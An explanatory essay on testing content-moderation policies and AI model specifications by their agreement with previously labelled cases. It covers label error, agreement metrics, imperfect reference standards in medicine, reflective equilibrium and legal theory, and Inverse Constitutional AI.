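# Can a specification be judged by how well it reproduces old labels?

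## What does it mean to test a written rule against old labels?

A specification is a written rule, or a set of rules, for deciding cases. Examples include a social media platform's content policy and the document, usually called a model spec or a constitution, in which an AI company sets out how its models should behave. Organisations revise these texts often and need some way to tell whether a new version is any good. A common way is to take cases that people have already judged, apply the new text to them, and count how often the two sets of verdicts agree.

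Suppose a platform has rewritten its harassment policy and has 1,000 comments that its moderators labelled as harassment or not under the previous policy. To test the new policy, the platform has a reader apply it to each comment in turn, without seeing the old label, and decide whether the comment is harassment. The reader can be a person or, increasingly, a language model. The platform then counts how many decisions match the old labels and calculates a score from the counts. If it has two drafts of the policy, it can test both and see which scores higher.

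Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test in *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*. Their program starts from a short definition of a category such as violence, searches the web and drafts a full moderation policy. To grade the drafts, they kept the reader and the labelled examples fixed and changed only the policy. With Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, the average score over five categories rose from 0.752 with the bare definition to 0.792 with the drafted policy.

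Such a number depends on the specification, the reader and the labels together, and a change in any of them can move it. Wu and colleagues also graded policies that OpenAI's general-purpose research agent had drafted. On violence, with Llama as the reader, the agent's policy scored 0.738 and their own scored 0.717. The order reversed when Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B was the reader, with the agent's policy at 0.763 and theirs at 0.784. Gaps of two points may be partly noise, but if a drafter had only one of the two models, the policy they picked would have depended on which model it was.

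Readers can differ by much more than that. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same harassment test in *CoPE*. Their own small model, trained to follow policy texts closely, scored 73%, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50% and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 30%. GPT-4o was right every time it flagged something, but it caught only 17% of the violations. The comparison favours the group's own model, since they also produced the labels. Even so, a policy writer who had tested the policy only on GPT-4o would have had good reason to think the policy was hopeless.

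The wording of a definition also matters. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) gives the example of "You are awful at this", which may count as toxic under an online game's rules but fall outside a definition of hate speech because it targets no protected group. In the study behind that essay, *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (2026), the same researchers had nine language models label five toxicity datasets under various definitions, some of them taken from other datasets. On a set of Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% under a definition made for gaming to 78.4% under one made for hate speech on Twitter. Switching models changed accuracy by about 5% on average. One borrowed definition averaged 82.6%, slightly above the 82.0% for the datasets' own definitions. The difference is small, and the borrowed definition may simply suit how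 the models already tend to label. Still, a dataset's own definition is not guaranteed to reproduce its labels better than a borrowed one.

*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the labels can matter. Its dataset contains 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, sorted into four levels of risk for content that sets men and women against each other. When the policy changed, 10,000 of the same posts received a different label. A reader that applied the new policy without error would therefore score 80% against the old labels.

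### Where the gold labels come from

The label that the test treats as correct is called the gold label, and it is usually made in one of two ways. The simplest is to have several annotators label each comment and keep the majority verdict. A vote of three to none and a vote of two to one then produce the same gold label, so the label doesn't show whether anyone disagreed. The other is to have a more experienced person, called an adjudicator, settle the cases on which the first annotators differ or label everything directly.

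Pinterest uses the second method. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a "golden set" that trained specialists label and adjudicate, and the company measures everyone else against it. On the golden set for adult content, the majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. Pinterest grades that majority vote against the specialists' labels, whereas in many public datasets it would have counted as the truth.

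Machines now also do part of the work. Chakrabarti and colleagues wrote each policy in two wordings with the same meaning, had an automated system label the content under both, and sent people only the items where the two labels differed. If the system made the same error under both wordings, nobody would catch it at that stage, and it could end up in the gold labels.

What the annotators were asked matters more than who they are. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the terms that most of the field now uses for two kinds of instruction. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, and the dataset works like a very detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they set their own view aside and apply one stated rule. Röttger and colleagues regard neither as better in itself, but they object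 that most datasets were built without anyone choosing between them. The resulting labels are neither a proper survey of opinion nor a consistent application of a single rule.

They illustrated the difference with a small experiment. Sixty annotators, randomly split into three groups of twenty, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The prescriptive group received detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. Average agreement between annotators was 73.9% in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. People given only a sentence or two of definition seem to fall back on their own opinion, so a dataset intended to be prescriptive can be descriptive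 in practice. The sample was small and came from one corpus, but the gap between the prescriptive group and the other two is too wide to attribute to chance.

### From counts to a score

Suppose the moderators had marked 30 of the 1,000 comments as harassment under the old policy, and the reader, applying the new one, flags 40. The two sets have 10 comments in common.

| | Old label: harassment | Old label: not harassment | Total |
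|---|---|---|---|
| New policy: harassment | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| New policy: not harassment | 20 | 940 | 960 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Accuracy, the share of comments on which verdict and label match, is (10 + 940) / 1,000, or 95%. A policy that prohibited nothing would score higher, at 97%, because it would match the labels on all 970 harmless comments.

Precision, recall and F1 all exclude the easy matches, the 940 comments that no one flagged. Precision is the share of the reader's flags that the labels confirm, here 10 of 40, or 25%. Recall is the share of the labelled violations that the reader found, here 10 of 30, or 33%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low unless both are reasonably high. Here it is 0.29.

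Cohen's kappa takes another route and asks how much of the agreement would have arisen by chance. Its formula is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement, 0.95, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the reader had scattered its 40 flags at random. Chance would make both columns read "harassment" with probability 0.04 × 0.03 = 0.0012, and both read "not harassment" with probability 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.9312. So p_e is 0.9324, and

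κ = (0.95 − 0.9324) / (1 − 0.9324) = 0.0176 / 0.0676 ≈ 0.26.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The policy that prohibits nothing has a kappa of exactly 0, even though it is 97% accurate.

Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that it appears when nearly all the cases fall under one outcome, either because that outcome is very common or because one of the judges keeps choosing it. Kappa can even be negative while the observed agreement is high, and *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* says the same of the whole family of such measures. If the two sets of 30 and 40 flags had overlapped on only one comment, accuracy would still have been 93.2% and kappa would have been just below zero.

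The mix of cases in the test set matters as much as the choice of formula. If the platform had picked 500 comments labelled as harassment and 500 labelled as harmless, an accuracy of 95% would have meant a kappa of 0.90. Pinterest balances its adult-content set in roughly this way, but a set balanced like this no longer resembles what users post. On a random sample, most verdicts hardly depend on the policy's wording. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared verdicts on random posts as the policy prompt grew more detailed. For both models it checked, between 95% and 96% of verdicts stayed the same throughout. Any difference between two drafts of a policy on such a sample has to come from the remaining few per cent.

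All of these formulas count a match the same way whether the rule and the label are both right or both wrong.

### Who runs the test, and for what

Moderation teams run this test routinely, often keeping the policy fixed to evaluate the person or model applying it. Engineers at Pinterest change the instructions they give a language model, score the result against the golden set, and can set a pass mark in advance, such as beating an ordinary human reviewer by a stated margin. Companies that build classifiers that read a policy at run time do much the same. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger model matched the golden labels on every supplied policy for 46.3% of inputs. This is a strict standard, since one miss on one policy fails the whole input. In a test close to the one imagined above, OpenAI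 also scored its models on a moderation dataset from 2022 using its current internal policies, after adapting one of the policies to allow for later changes. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models reached an F1 of 82.9%.

People who write constitutions test the text itself. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026), a paper from Cisco, describes a harassment rule whose first version scored an F1 of 0.47 against human labels on 392 conversations. The paper's figures imply an accuracy of about 92%, so that version looks good or poor depending on the measure. It missed 26 conversations that the annotators called harassment. In 17 of these, a user wanted defamatory material about a named politician, and the rule expressly excluded political criticism of public figures. After a series of narrow amendments, F1 rose to 0.65.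 The score cannot show whether the first version or the annotators were wrong about those 17.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) applied the idea to the company's Model Spec. About 1,000 people ranked four possible answers per prompt, a reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and the two agreed about 80% of the time. OpenAI warned that another model might interpret the Spec differently. It then changed the Spec to address some of the disagreements and chose not to for others.

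These users want different things from the comparison, and some want to reproduce an existing practice. Pinterest used to estimate how common violating content was by having three people label each sampled item. It now has a language model label the items, at less than a thirtieth of the cost, and it needs the new figures to measure the same thing as the old ones. The question for such a specification is how closely the new labels must match the old ones, and on which cases, before the specification and the model applying it can replace the human labelers.

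Another aim is to put into words what moderators have in effect been doing. Berlin and Swanda began their harassment rule partly with this aim, merging the public definition with the rulings that reviewers had collected in a workbook and the logic in a classification prompt. A list of forbidden words might match the labels just as well as a careful account of what the moderators were looking for. Does a high score then show that the text states the rule they followed, or only that it produces the same verdicts?

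Sometimes the aim is to replace the old practice, as with the rewritten harassment policy. After a policy update, Pinterest's specialists relabel the golden set, study which labels changed, and score everyone against the new labels alone. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related practice of keeping numbered versions of each policy and periodically relabelling older material so that figures stay comparable. But relabelling takes expert time, and a platform without it has only the 1,000 old verdicts. If the new policy is meant to change some of those verdicts, it is unclear what a match counts for or what a mismatch counts against.

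## Is the test circular, and does that make it worthless?

The objection to the test is that it is circular. Moderators produced the old labels by applying the old policy, so the labels reflect that policy and the moderators' mistakes. Agreement with them measures how close the new policy is to the old one. If the platform rewrote the policy because it gave the wrong result in some cases, every case the new policy corrects lowers its score.

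*ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the report on a Google model that checks images against safety policies, gives examples of images that an existing dataset had labelled as illegal activity, sexual content or violence. Annotators who applied the model's own policies to these images found no violation. A reader that correctly cleared them would have been marked wrong on each one if scored against the original labels.

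More careful annotators would not solve this, because labels can be consistent and still follow a standard that the new rule was not meant to meet. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one AI judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the ratings of three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, but the experts' ratings predicted them no better than the judge's scores did. Both groups would have passed a check for annotator noise, yet anyone who tested the judge only against the crowdworkers would have rejected it.

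Still, the charge of circularity is weaker than it seems, because moderators label a comment after reading the comment as well as the policy, and the old and new policies agree about most of what users post. Both prohibit death threats and allow recipes, for example, so the old labels on such comments are good evidence of how the new policy would treat them. The remaining labels cause the problem, and simple arithmetic shows how large it can be.

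### What the score rewards

A label counts as wrong here if it differs from the intended verdict, which is the verdict that the people responsible for the policy would endorse on full consideration. This can happen because a moderator misapplied the old policy, or because the moderator applied it correctly but the policy itself was mistaken. Some comments may have no intended verdict, since people might still disagree after considering everything. The arithmetic covers only the comments that have one.

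Let *a* be the share of cases on which the new specification gives the wrong verdict, *b* the share on which the label is wrong, and *c* the share on which both are wrong. Verdict and label can match in two ways. Both can be right, which happens on 1 − a − b + c of the cases (take away both groups of errors, then add back the cases taken away twice). Or both can be wrong, which happens on c of them, because when the only possible verdicts are yes and no, two wrong verdicts are always the same. Adding the two gives

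agreement = 1 − a − b + 2c

and the same expression rearranged is

agreement = (1 − b) − (a − c) + c.

The first term, 1 − b, is the share of labels that are right, and it is the same for every specification tested on the set. The second subtracts the specification's unshared errors, the ones it makes where the label is right. The third adds its shared errors, the ones it has in common with the labels. So on correctly labelled cases the test works as it should, and on wrongly labelled cases it works backwards. (With more than two possible verdicts, such as the four risk levels in the Xiaohongshu dataset, two wrong verdicts can differ, and the reward for shared errors is smaller.)

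Suppose that 150 of the platform's 1,000 labels are wrong. Five possible rules would score as follows.

| Rule | Wrong verdicts | Of which shared with the labels | Agreement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless rule | 0 | 0 | 85% |
| Rule whose errors are all shared | 100 | 100 | 95% |
| Rule whose errors are half shared | 100 | 50 | 85% |
| Rule whose errors are independent of the labels' | 100 | 15 | 78% |
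| Exact copy of the labels | 150 | 150 | 100% |

The flawless rule scores ten points lower than one rule with 100 mistakes and the same as another. In general, a rule outscores the flawless one when more than half of its errors also appear in the old labels. The three rules with 100 mistakes are equally accurate, but their scores range from 78% to 95%.

The problem is worse for someone who revises a policy step by step. If a drafter starts from the copy and corrects its wrong verdicts one at a time, each correction lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point, and the flawless rule at the end scores 85%. A drafter who keeps only the changes that raise the score would reject every correction.

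If the platform knew what share of the labels were wrong, it could use the score to put limits on the rule's error rate. If b is that share and d is the share of cases where the rule and the labels disagree, the rule must be wrong on at least the difference between b and d, and on at most b + d. When 15% of labels are wrong, a score of 95% proves that the rule is wrong on 10% to 20% of cases. A score of 85% means that its error rate could be anywhere from 0% to 30%, while a score of 50% means that it is wrong on at least 35% of cases. The platform can therefore use mostly correct labels to reject a very bad rule, but not to pick the best of several decent ones.

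Reversals like those in the table also occur with real data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) examined image classifiers, for which people can usually agree on the right answer. The researchers corrected the label errors they found in well-known test sets, then removed correctly labelled images one at a time to increase the share of originally mislabelled ones. At certain points, two models swapped ranks. The researchers concluded that where label errors are common, choosing a model by its score on the original labels is more likely to lead to one that does worse on the corrected labels.

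### When better rules still score higher

The test does rank rules correctly if their errors have nothing to do with the labels' errors. In that case the share of cases on which both are wrong is simply a × b, and the formula becomes

agreement = 1 − b − a(1 − 2b).

As long as fewer than half the labels are wrong, 1 − 2b is positive and a rule with fewer errors scores higher, but the wrong labels shrink the gaps between rules. With 15% of labels wrong, 1 − 2b is 0.7. A rule with no errors scores 85%, one with 50 errors scores 81.5%, and one with 100 errors scores 78%. A real difference of five points therefore appears as 3.5, and the platform needs roughly twice as many cases to detect it. With 40% of labels wrong, the same difference appears as one point. At 50%, the score can't distinguish between rules, and above 50% it ranks rules with more errors higher.

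But a policy and its predecessor are unlikely to be independent. Drafters usually edit the old text instead of starting again, and any mistaken clause they keep will produce the same wrong verdicts as before. Some comments are also hard for anyone to judge. Sarcasm that misled the moderators may well mislead the language model that applies the new policy.

If a draft and the moderators both tend to let harassment through, some of their errors will overlap even if they are otherwise unrelated. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 comments really are harassment, and that the moderators missed 40 of these and made no other mistakes. A lenient draft misses 50 of the 100. Its misses are unrelated to the moderators', so by chance 20 of them are the same. It disagrees with the labels on the 30 comments that only it missed and the 20 that only the moderators missed, so it agrees on 950, or 95%. A strict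 draft catches all 100 but wrongly flags 30 harmless comments. It disagrees with the labels on those 30 and on the 40 the moderators missed, so it agrees on 930, or 93%. The lenient draft scores higher even though it makes 50 errors and the strict draft makes 30.

### How medicine handles an imperfect standard

Biostatisticians have studied this problem for decades, because a new medical test can often be compared only with an older, less accurate one. They call the comparison method a reference standard, or an imperfect reference standard if it makes mistakes. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that two tests can agree and both be wrong. Agreement will be poor whether the new test is better or worse than the comparison method, and the FDA says there is "no statistical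 solution" for telling which is the case. When the comparison method isn't an accepted reference standard, the agency therefore asks manufacturers to report "positive percent agreement" instead of "sensitivity", the medical term for recall, although the calculation is identical. A platform could likewise report agreement with last year's labels instead of accuracy.

Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated a classifier that was right 80% of the time and graded it against labels that were right 90% of the time. Its apparent accuracy was 74% when its errors were independent of the errors in the labels, and 90% when it shared every error in the labels. The formula above gives the same two figures.

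Other measures can be further off, especially when the category is rare. In one of Foody's examples, 100 of 1,000 cases are truly positive. Labels with a 10% error rate in each direction mark 90 of these as positive, along with 90 of the 900 negatives, so half of the positive labels are wrong. Of the cases labeled positive, the classifier flags 72 of the 90 true positives and, by mistake, 18 of the 90 negatives. Its recall therefore appears to be 90 out of 180, or 50%, though it really finds 80% of the positives. In that example, the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors. When the errors are shared, the distortion goes the other way, and a classifier that does no better than chance can appear to perform reasonably well. When such a classifier shared all the errors of labels that were 30% wrong, its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect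 classifier, came out as high as 0.65.

*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a similar hypothetical example. An old test detects only half of the people with typhoid, and a new one detects 80%. If the two tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the new test appears to detect 96% when judged against the old one.

When the error rate of the labels is known and the errors are independent, the true error rate of the specification can be calculated. In the harassment example, solving the formula for a gives a = (1 − b − agreement) / (1 − 2b). With a score of 78% and 15% of labels wrong, a is 10%. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, apply a correction of this kind to a study of 261 patients with HIV, which compared a cell-sample test for precancerous lesions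 with biopsy. Biopsy finds only 74% of such lesions and correctly clears 91% of people without them. The correction raised the cell test's estimated sensitivity from 65% to 89%.

That correction assumes that the two tests err independently. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found that it failed in simulations with correlated errors. It could also return impossible values, such as a sensitivity above 100%, when fewer than 10% of patients had the condition. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) arrives at the same condition for AI judges. Calibrating a judge on fallible human labels measures how well it agrees with the annotator. Knowing the human error rates allows a correction only if, given the true answer, the judge's errors are independent of the annotator's.

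Collecting several imperfect sets of labels only partly helps. Statisticians can treat the truth as a hidden variable and estimate the error rates of all the sets together, a method called latent class analysis, but they have to assume something about how the errors are related. In *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) note that models with different assumptions can all fit the data well and still give different error rates. Analyzing the verdicts alone cannot show how many errors a rule shares with its labels. Someone has to re-examine cases, including some where the rule and label agree, because reviewing only the mismatches would miss every shared error.

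The comparison with medicine has a limit. A patient either has a lesion or doesn't, and a better test or the later course of the disease may show which. But no later observation will settle whether a cruel joke about a politician is harassment. People can correct a verdict on the joke only by thinking more about the joke and the rule, and they will draw on the same sort of judgments that produced the labels, so the test again seems circular.

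### Can rules and judgments justify each other?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that a circle of this kind need not be vicious. He asked what justifies the rules of logic, and answered that people amend a rule when it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference when it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. The rules and the accepted inferences therefore justify each other. Goodman saw that this was circular but thought neither needed any other justification.

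John Rawls brought the idea into moral philosophy in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. A person begins with judgments about cases, looks for principles that account for them, and revises whichever of the two seems less secure until they agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

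Suppose a draft of the harassment policy prohibits repeated unwanted messages. In one old case, a journalist wrote to a minister six times to ask for a comment, and the moderators let the messages stand. After reconsidering the rule in light of that decision, the drafters agree with the moderators and add an exception. In another old case, forty people each sent the same teenager one mildly unkind message, and the moderators cleared every message because none was serious by itself. The drafters think about why repeated messages are harmful, decide that forty senders do the same damage as one persistent sender, and change the labels. Scoring both changes by agreement with the old labels would reward the exception and penalise the correction.

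Rawls started only from considered judgments, those that people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. He set aside hesitant judgments too. Many labels would not qualify. A moderator who sees a comment without the conversation around it lacks relevant information, and one who must review hundreds of comments in a shift has a reason to choose the quicker answer. A platform might imitate Rawls by keeping only the labels on which all its annotators agreed. But Joseph Raz objected that a lack of confidence is no reason to dismiss a judgment at the outset. The doubtful labels could include the cases in which moderators partly recognized that the old policy was wrong.

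Narrow and wide reflective equilibrium differ in how much a person's initial judgments may change. In the narrow version, the person looks for the principles that best match those judgments and allows only minor corrections. In the wide version, they also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theory from psychology, economics or other fields, and they may find that any of their judgments is mistaken. Rawls and his follower Norman Daniels described the narrow version but did not endorse it. Testing a policy against a fixed set of labels is stricter than the narrow version because it allows no corrections.

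The objections to reflective equilibrium resemble the reasons for distrusting old labels. Richard Brandt argued in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think that strongly believing something at the outset makes it credible. If the starting judgments have no credibility, making them consistent produces only a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out that the standard account would have to accept even the considered judgment that killing at random is morally required. Judgments about cases also seem unstable. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and wording of moral problems affected professional philosophers' answers, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect.

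A related worry is that the method is conservative, because it begins with what people already believe and may only tidy up their prejudices. Defenders reply that these starting beliefs are provisional. Rawls allowed that a person's sense of justice might change radically, and some versions of the method let people abandon nearly everything they first believed. Catherine Elgin takes a position in between, presuming in favour of initial judgments but allowing people to give them up for a reason. People can also use what they learn about their biases to revise their answers, for example when they find out that the order of the questions swayed them.

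These replies have some force, but they have led other critics to complain that a method able to absorb every objection gives no guidance. T. M. Scanlon largely accepted that complaint, but he thought reflective equilibrium still had one rule, which is that no class of judgments or principles may be treated as settled in advance. A platform that freezes its labels breaks that rule. It also gives up the freedom to revise judgments, which all of the replies rely on, so it cannot defend its test by citing Goodman and Rawls.

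However, if the drafters change the labels whenever they find the new policy persuasive, agreement will rise even if the policy is bad. Similarly, the FDA warns that in medicine, a standard that incorporates results from the new test is likely to be biased in the test's favour. It advises experts who have to construct a standard to do so independently of those results. So once the drafters have adjusted the rules and labels to fit each other, agreement between them shows that the work is finished, but it is no longer evidence that the work was done well.

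Daniels dealt with a similar problem with an independence constraint. In a wide equilibrium, background theories are supposed to give principles extra support, but they can do this only if they don't rest on the same judgments that the principles were meant to explain. Otherwise the same evidence gets counted twice. For a harassment policy, independent support might come from research on how harassing messages affect the people who receive them, or from a view about free expression that the drafters hold for other reasons.

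Rawls had in mind one person working out their own view, whereas old labels are usually other people's judgments. Alice Baderin proposed a public form of the method that is closer to the drafter's position. In it, a philosopher reasons from the public's judgments about particular cases, but not from the public's theories. One attraction is that members of the public reach their judgments without the philosopher's principles in mind, so their judgments provide some check on those principles. The philosopher may reject any of the judgments, but someone who never changes a principle in response isn't really using the method. Moderators applying the old policy are less independent than the public in Baderin's version, since they had a rule in mind, though not the new one.

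### Fit and justification in law

Judges have to reconcile general rules with past decisions, and they can't relabel those decisions as freely as a philosopher can. In *Law's Empire* (1986), Ronald Dworkin gives past decisions a definite but limited role in how judges should do this. An interpretation of the law must first fit the existing decisions well enough. Among the interpretations that pass, the judge should choose the one that best justifies the law.

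Dworkin's main illustration is an English case, *McLoughlin v O'Brian*. A woman learned about two hours after a road accident that it had killed one of her children and injured others in her family. She saw the survivors at the hospital and later sued the driver for the shock she had suffered. In earlier cases where courts awarded damages for shock, the person had been at the scene or arrived soon afterwards. Dworkin considers six principles that might explain those decisions. One is that people have a right to damages for shock suffered at the scene but not for shock suffered later. It fits the earlier decisions, so it would have been a leading candidate under an agreement score, but Dworkin rejects it because it draws an arbitrary line and states no principle of justice.

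Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), applies this account to getting AI systems to act on human values. He compares fit to the first stage of a language model's training, in which the model learns the patterns in a huge body of text, and justification to the later stage, in which developers use a constitution to select among the model's possible answers. He notes that Dworkin's fit differs from the statistical kind. A judge discards interpretations that miss most of the important precedents or express no plausible principle, while a model in its first stage of training fits whatever text it gets. Caputo proposes that constitutions should rank their principles, so that higher ones guide the application of lower ones. He also proposes using a record of approved decisions in difficult cases to give vague words such as "fair" a more definite meaning.

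Dworkin treats fit as a threshold, which is useful for someone testing a policy. With a pass mark of 80%, four of the five rules in the table would pass, and only the one with independent errors would fail. The copy's perfect score would give it no advantage over the flawless rule, which scores 85%, and the choice between them would depend on their merits. But a pass mark above 1 − b would exclude the flawless rule, and the platform doesn't know b. Even a low threshold also favours drafts that repeat the moderators' mistakes, since the rule that fails has no more errors than two of the rules that pass. Dworkin's own version is less mechanical because it gives more weight to the most important precedents. Departing from the old labels on a hundred borderline jokes would count less against a policy than departing from them on ten death threats.

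The legal scholar Cass Sunstein would give past decisions more weight than this. He thinks lawyers reason mainly by analogy between cases, and that firm convictions about particular cases deserve priority over general principles. He argues that people who disagree about morality can often agree on a result, and that a grand principle can justify almost anything if nobody checks it against cases. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Justice Holmes argued from the general welfare and did not test that idea against the narrower principles behind other decisions. The danger of unchecked principles is probably the best argument for consulting old labels. A drafter with an attractive theory of harassment may not notice that it would ban much political satire until they apply it to real comments. But the cases Sunstein treats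 as fixed points can also lose that status. He listed *Roe v. Wade* as a fixed point, and Caputo remarks that it turned out not to be one.

Some moderation systems can now revise old labels, much as courts can overrule precedents. Lu and colleagues describe a system that decides new posts by a vote among similar past cases. When the policy changes, software searches for past cases that the change might affect, and moderators review them and update both the labels and the written rationales. Tian and colleagues explain that at Pinterest, before anyone changes the systems that enforce the policy, the policy team receives a chart showing how many items have moved from each old label to each new one.

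In both systems, staff take the new policy as given and change the labels to fit it. Reflective equilibrium also requires revising the policy in light of the labels, so an unexpected group of changed labels can be a reason to reconsider it. Pinterest's chart at least arrives early enough for that. Deciding whether to change the policy or the labels takes reasons, and the rationales that Lu and colleagues store with each case can help supply them. When a court publishes its grounds for a decision, a later court can see whether it still accepts them. The platform with 1,000 old verdicts has only the comments and the labels "harassment" or "not harassment". Its drafters can't tell why a moderator cleared the forty messages to the teenager, and as long as the labels stay fixed, they can improve the match only by changing the policy's text.

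## What happens when rules are written to reproduce labels?

Software can rewrite a policy to match fixed labels faster than drafters can. Several research groups have built programs that search for the written rules that best reproduce a set of labels. Much of this work builds on *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024). In Constitutional AI, a training method, people write a list of principles and a language model uses them to judge which answers are better. The inverse method starts from judgments people have already made and looks for principles that reproduce them.

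Each case consists of two texts, usually two answers to the same prompt, and the label records which one the annotator preferred. The program looks for the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

where p_o stands for the original preferences, p_M(c) for the preferences of a language model M that has read the constitution, and n for the largest number of principles allowed, usually five. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The agreement score is now the target instead of a check on a finished text. The limit on length matters, because a program free to write one principle per pair could simply copy the labels.

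The search has five steps:

1. Generating. A language model sees one pair with its label and proposes short principles that might explain the choice. One of its two prompts asks specifically for bad traits, since a single prompt rarely produced a good mix.
2. Clustering. The program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. Sampling. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
4. Testing. The model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and records whether it favours the first answer, the second or neither.
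5. Filtering. The program drops principles that don't improve the match or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones and keeps the top n.

Findeis and colleagues scored the constitution by giving it to a model and comparing the model's choices with the labels. They also scored the same model without a constitution, asking it only to pick the better answer.

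| Labels | Pairs scored | Unseen pairs? | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, arbitrary tastes | 30 | No | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Synthetic, conventional values | 30 | No | 100% | 92.2% |
| Synthetic, conventional values reversed | 30 | No | 0% | 84.4% |
| AlpacaEval | 65 | Yes | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| AlpacaEval reversed | 65 | Yes | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| AlpacaEval reversed, larger set | 324 | Yes | 33.8% | 61.5% |
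| Chatbot Arena, user A | 12 | No | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Chatbot Arena, user B | 9 | No | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| PRISM, group A | 30 | No | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| PRISM, group B | 80 | No | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The reader was OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo for the synthetic data and GPT-4o for the rest, and each figure is an average over six runs.

The researchers generated the synthetic labels from rules they had chosen, so they could compare the recovered principles with the original rules. One rule was to prefer lemon ice cream to raspberry. One recovered constitution included a principle favouring "a citrus flavor option", and another included one favouring "a tangy treat for refreshment". Both principles select the lemon answers in these pairs, but they would also favour lime, and raspberries are tangy too. A constitution can therefore reproduce the labels without stating the rule that generated them.

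Four people labelled each of the 648 pairs in AlpacaEval, and the majority vote was the gold label. GPT-4o matched these labels slightly less often with a constitution than without one. Its default choices already agreed with most of the annotators' preferences, so a score of 68.5% is little evidence about the constitution's five principles. Testing a specification this way requires knowing how the same model scores without it.

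### Reversing the labels

Findeis and colleagues then reversed every AlpacaEval label, so that the rejected answer became the preferred one, and ran the program again. The new constitutions included rules to choose answers with "incorrect or nonsensical logic" or answers that end abruptly. On pairs that the program had not been given, GPT-4o's choices matched the reversed labels 66.4% of the time with the new constitutions and 26.9% of the time without a constitution.

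The method was designed to adapt to any labels, and it scored almost as well on the reversed labels as on the originals, so the score doesn't show which set should be followed. A constitution that matches 66.4% of the reversed labels matches only 33.6% of the originals. If the originals were all correct, that 66.4% would be the constitution's error rate, which is what the formula in the previous section gives when every label is wrong.

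Nobody who read a rule favouring nonsensical logic would adopt it, so in this case reading the text is a better test than scoring it. Smaller faults are easier to miss. With the original labels, the first principle in the highest-scoring constitution was to prefer answers with redundant information, and principles favouring wordy or redundant answers appeared in three of the six runs. The other principles in that constitution, such as preferring practical examples, sound reasonable.

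Agreement again depended heavily on which model read the constitution. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and weaker model, read the same constitutions and agreed with the reversed labels only 39.5% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. On the larger set it reached 54.2%. Two of Anthropic's Claude models reached 59% and 60% with the best of the constitutions, and GPT-4o reached 70%.

Even GPT-4o's score may owe less to the five principles than it appears to. Inverting every choice GPT-4o makes without a constitution gives 72.3%, which is higher than its score with the constitutions. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few contrary principles may put the model into an "opposite persona", so that it reverses its choices even on pairs that no principle covers. If so, the details of the principles hardly affect the score.

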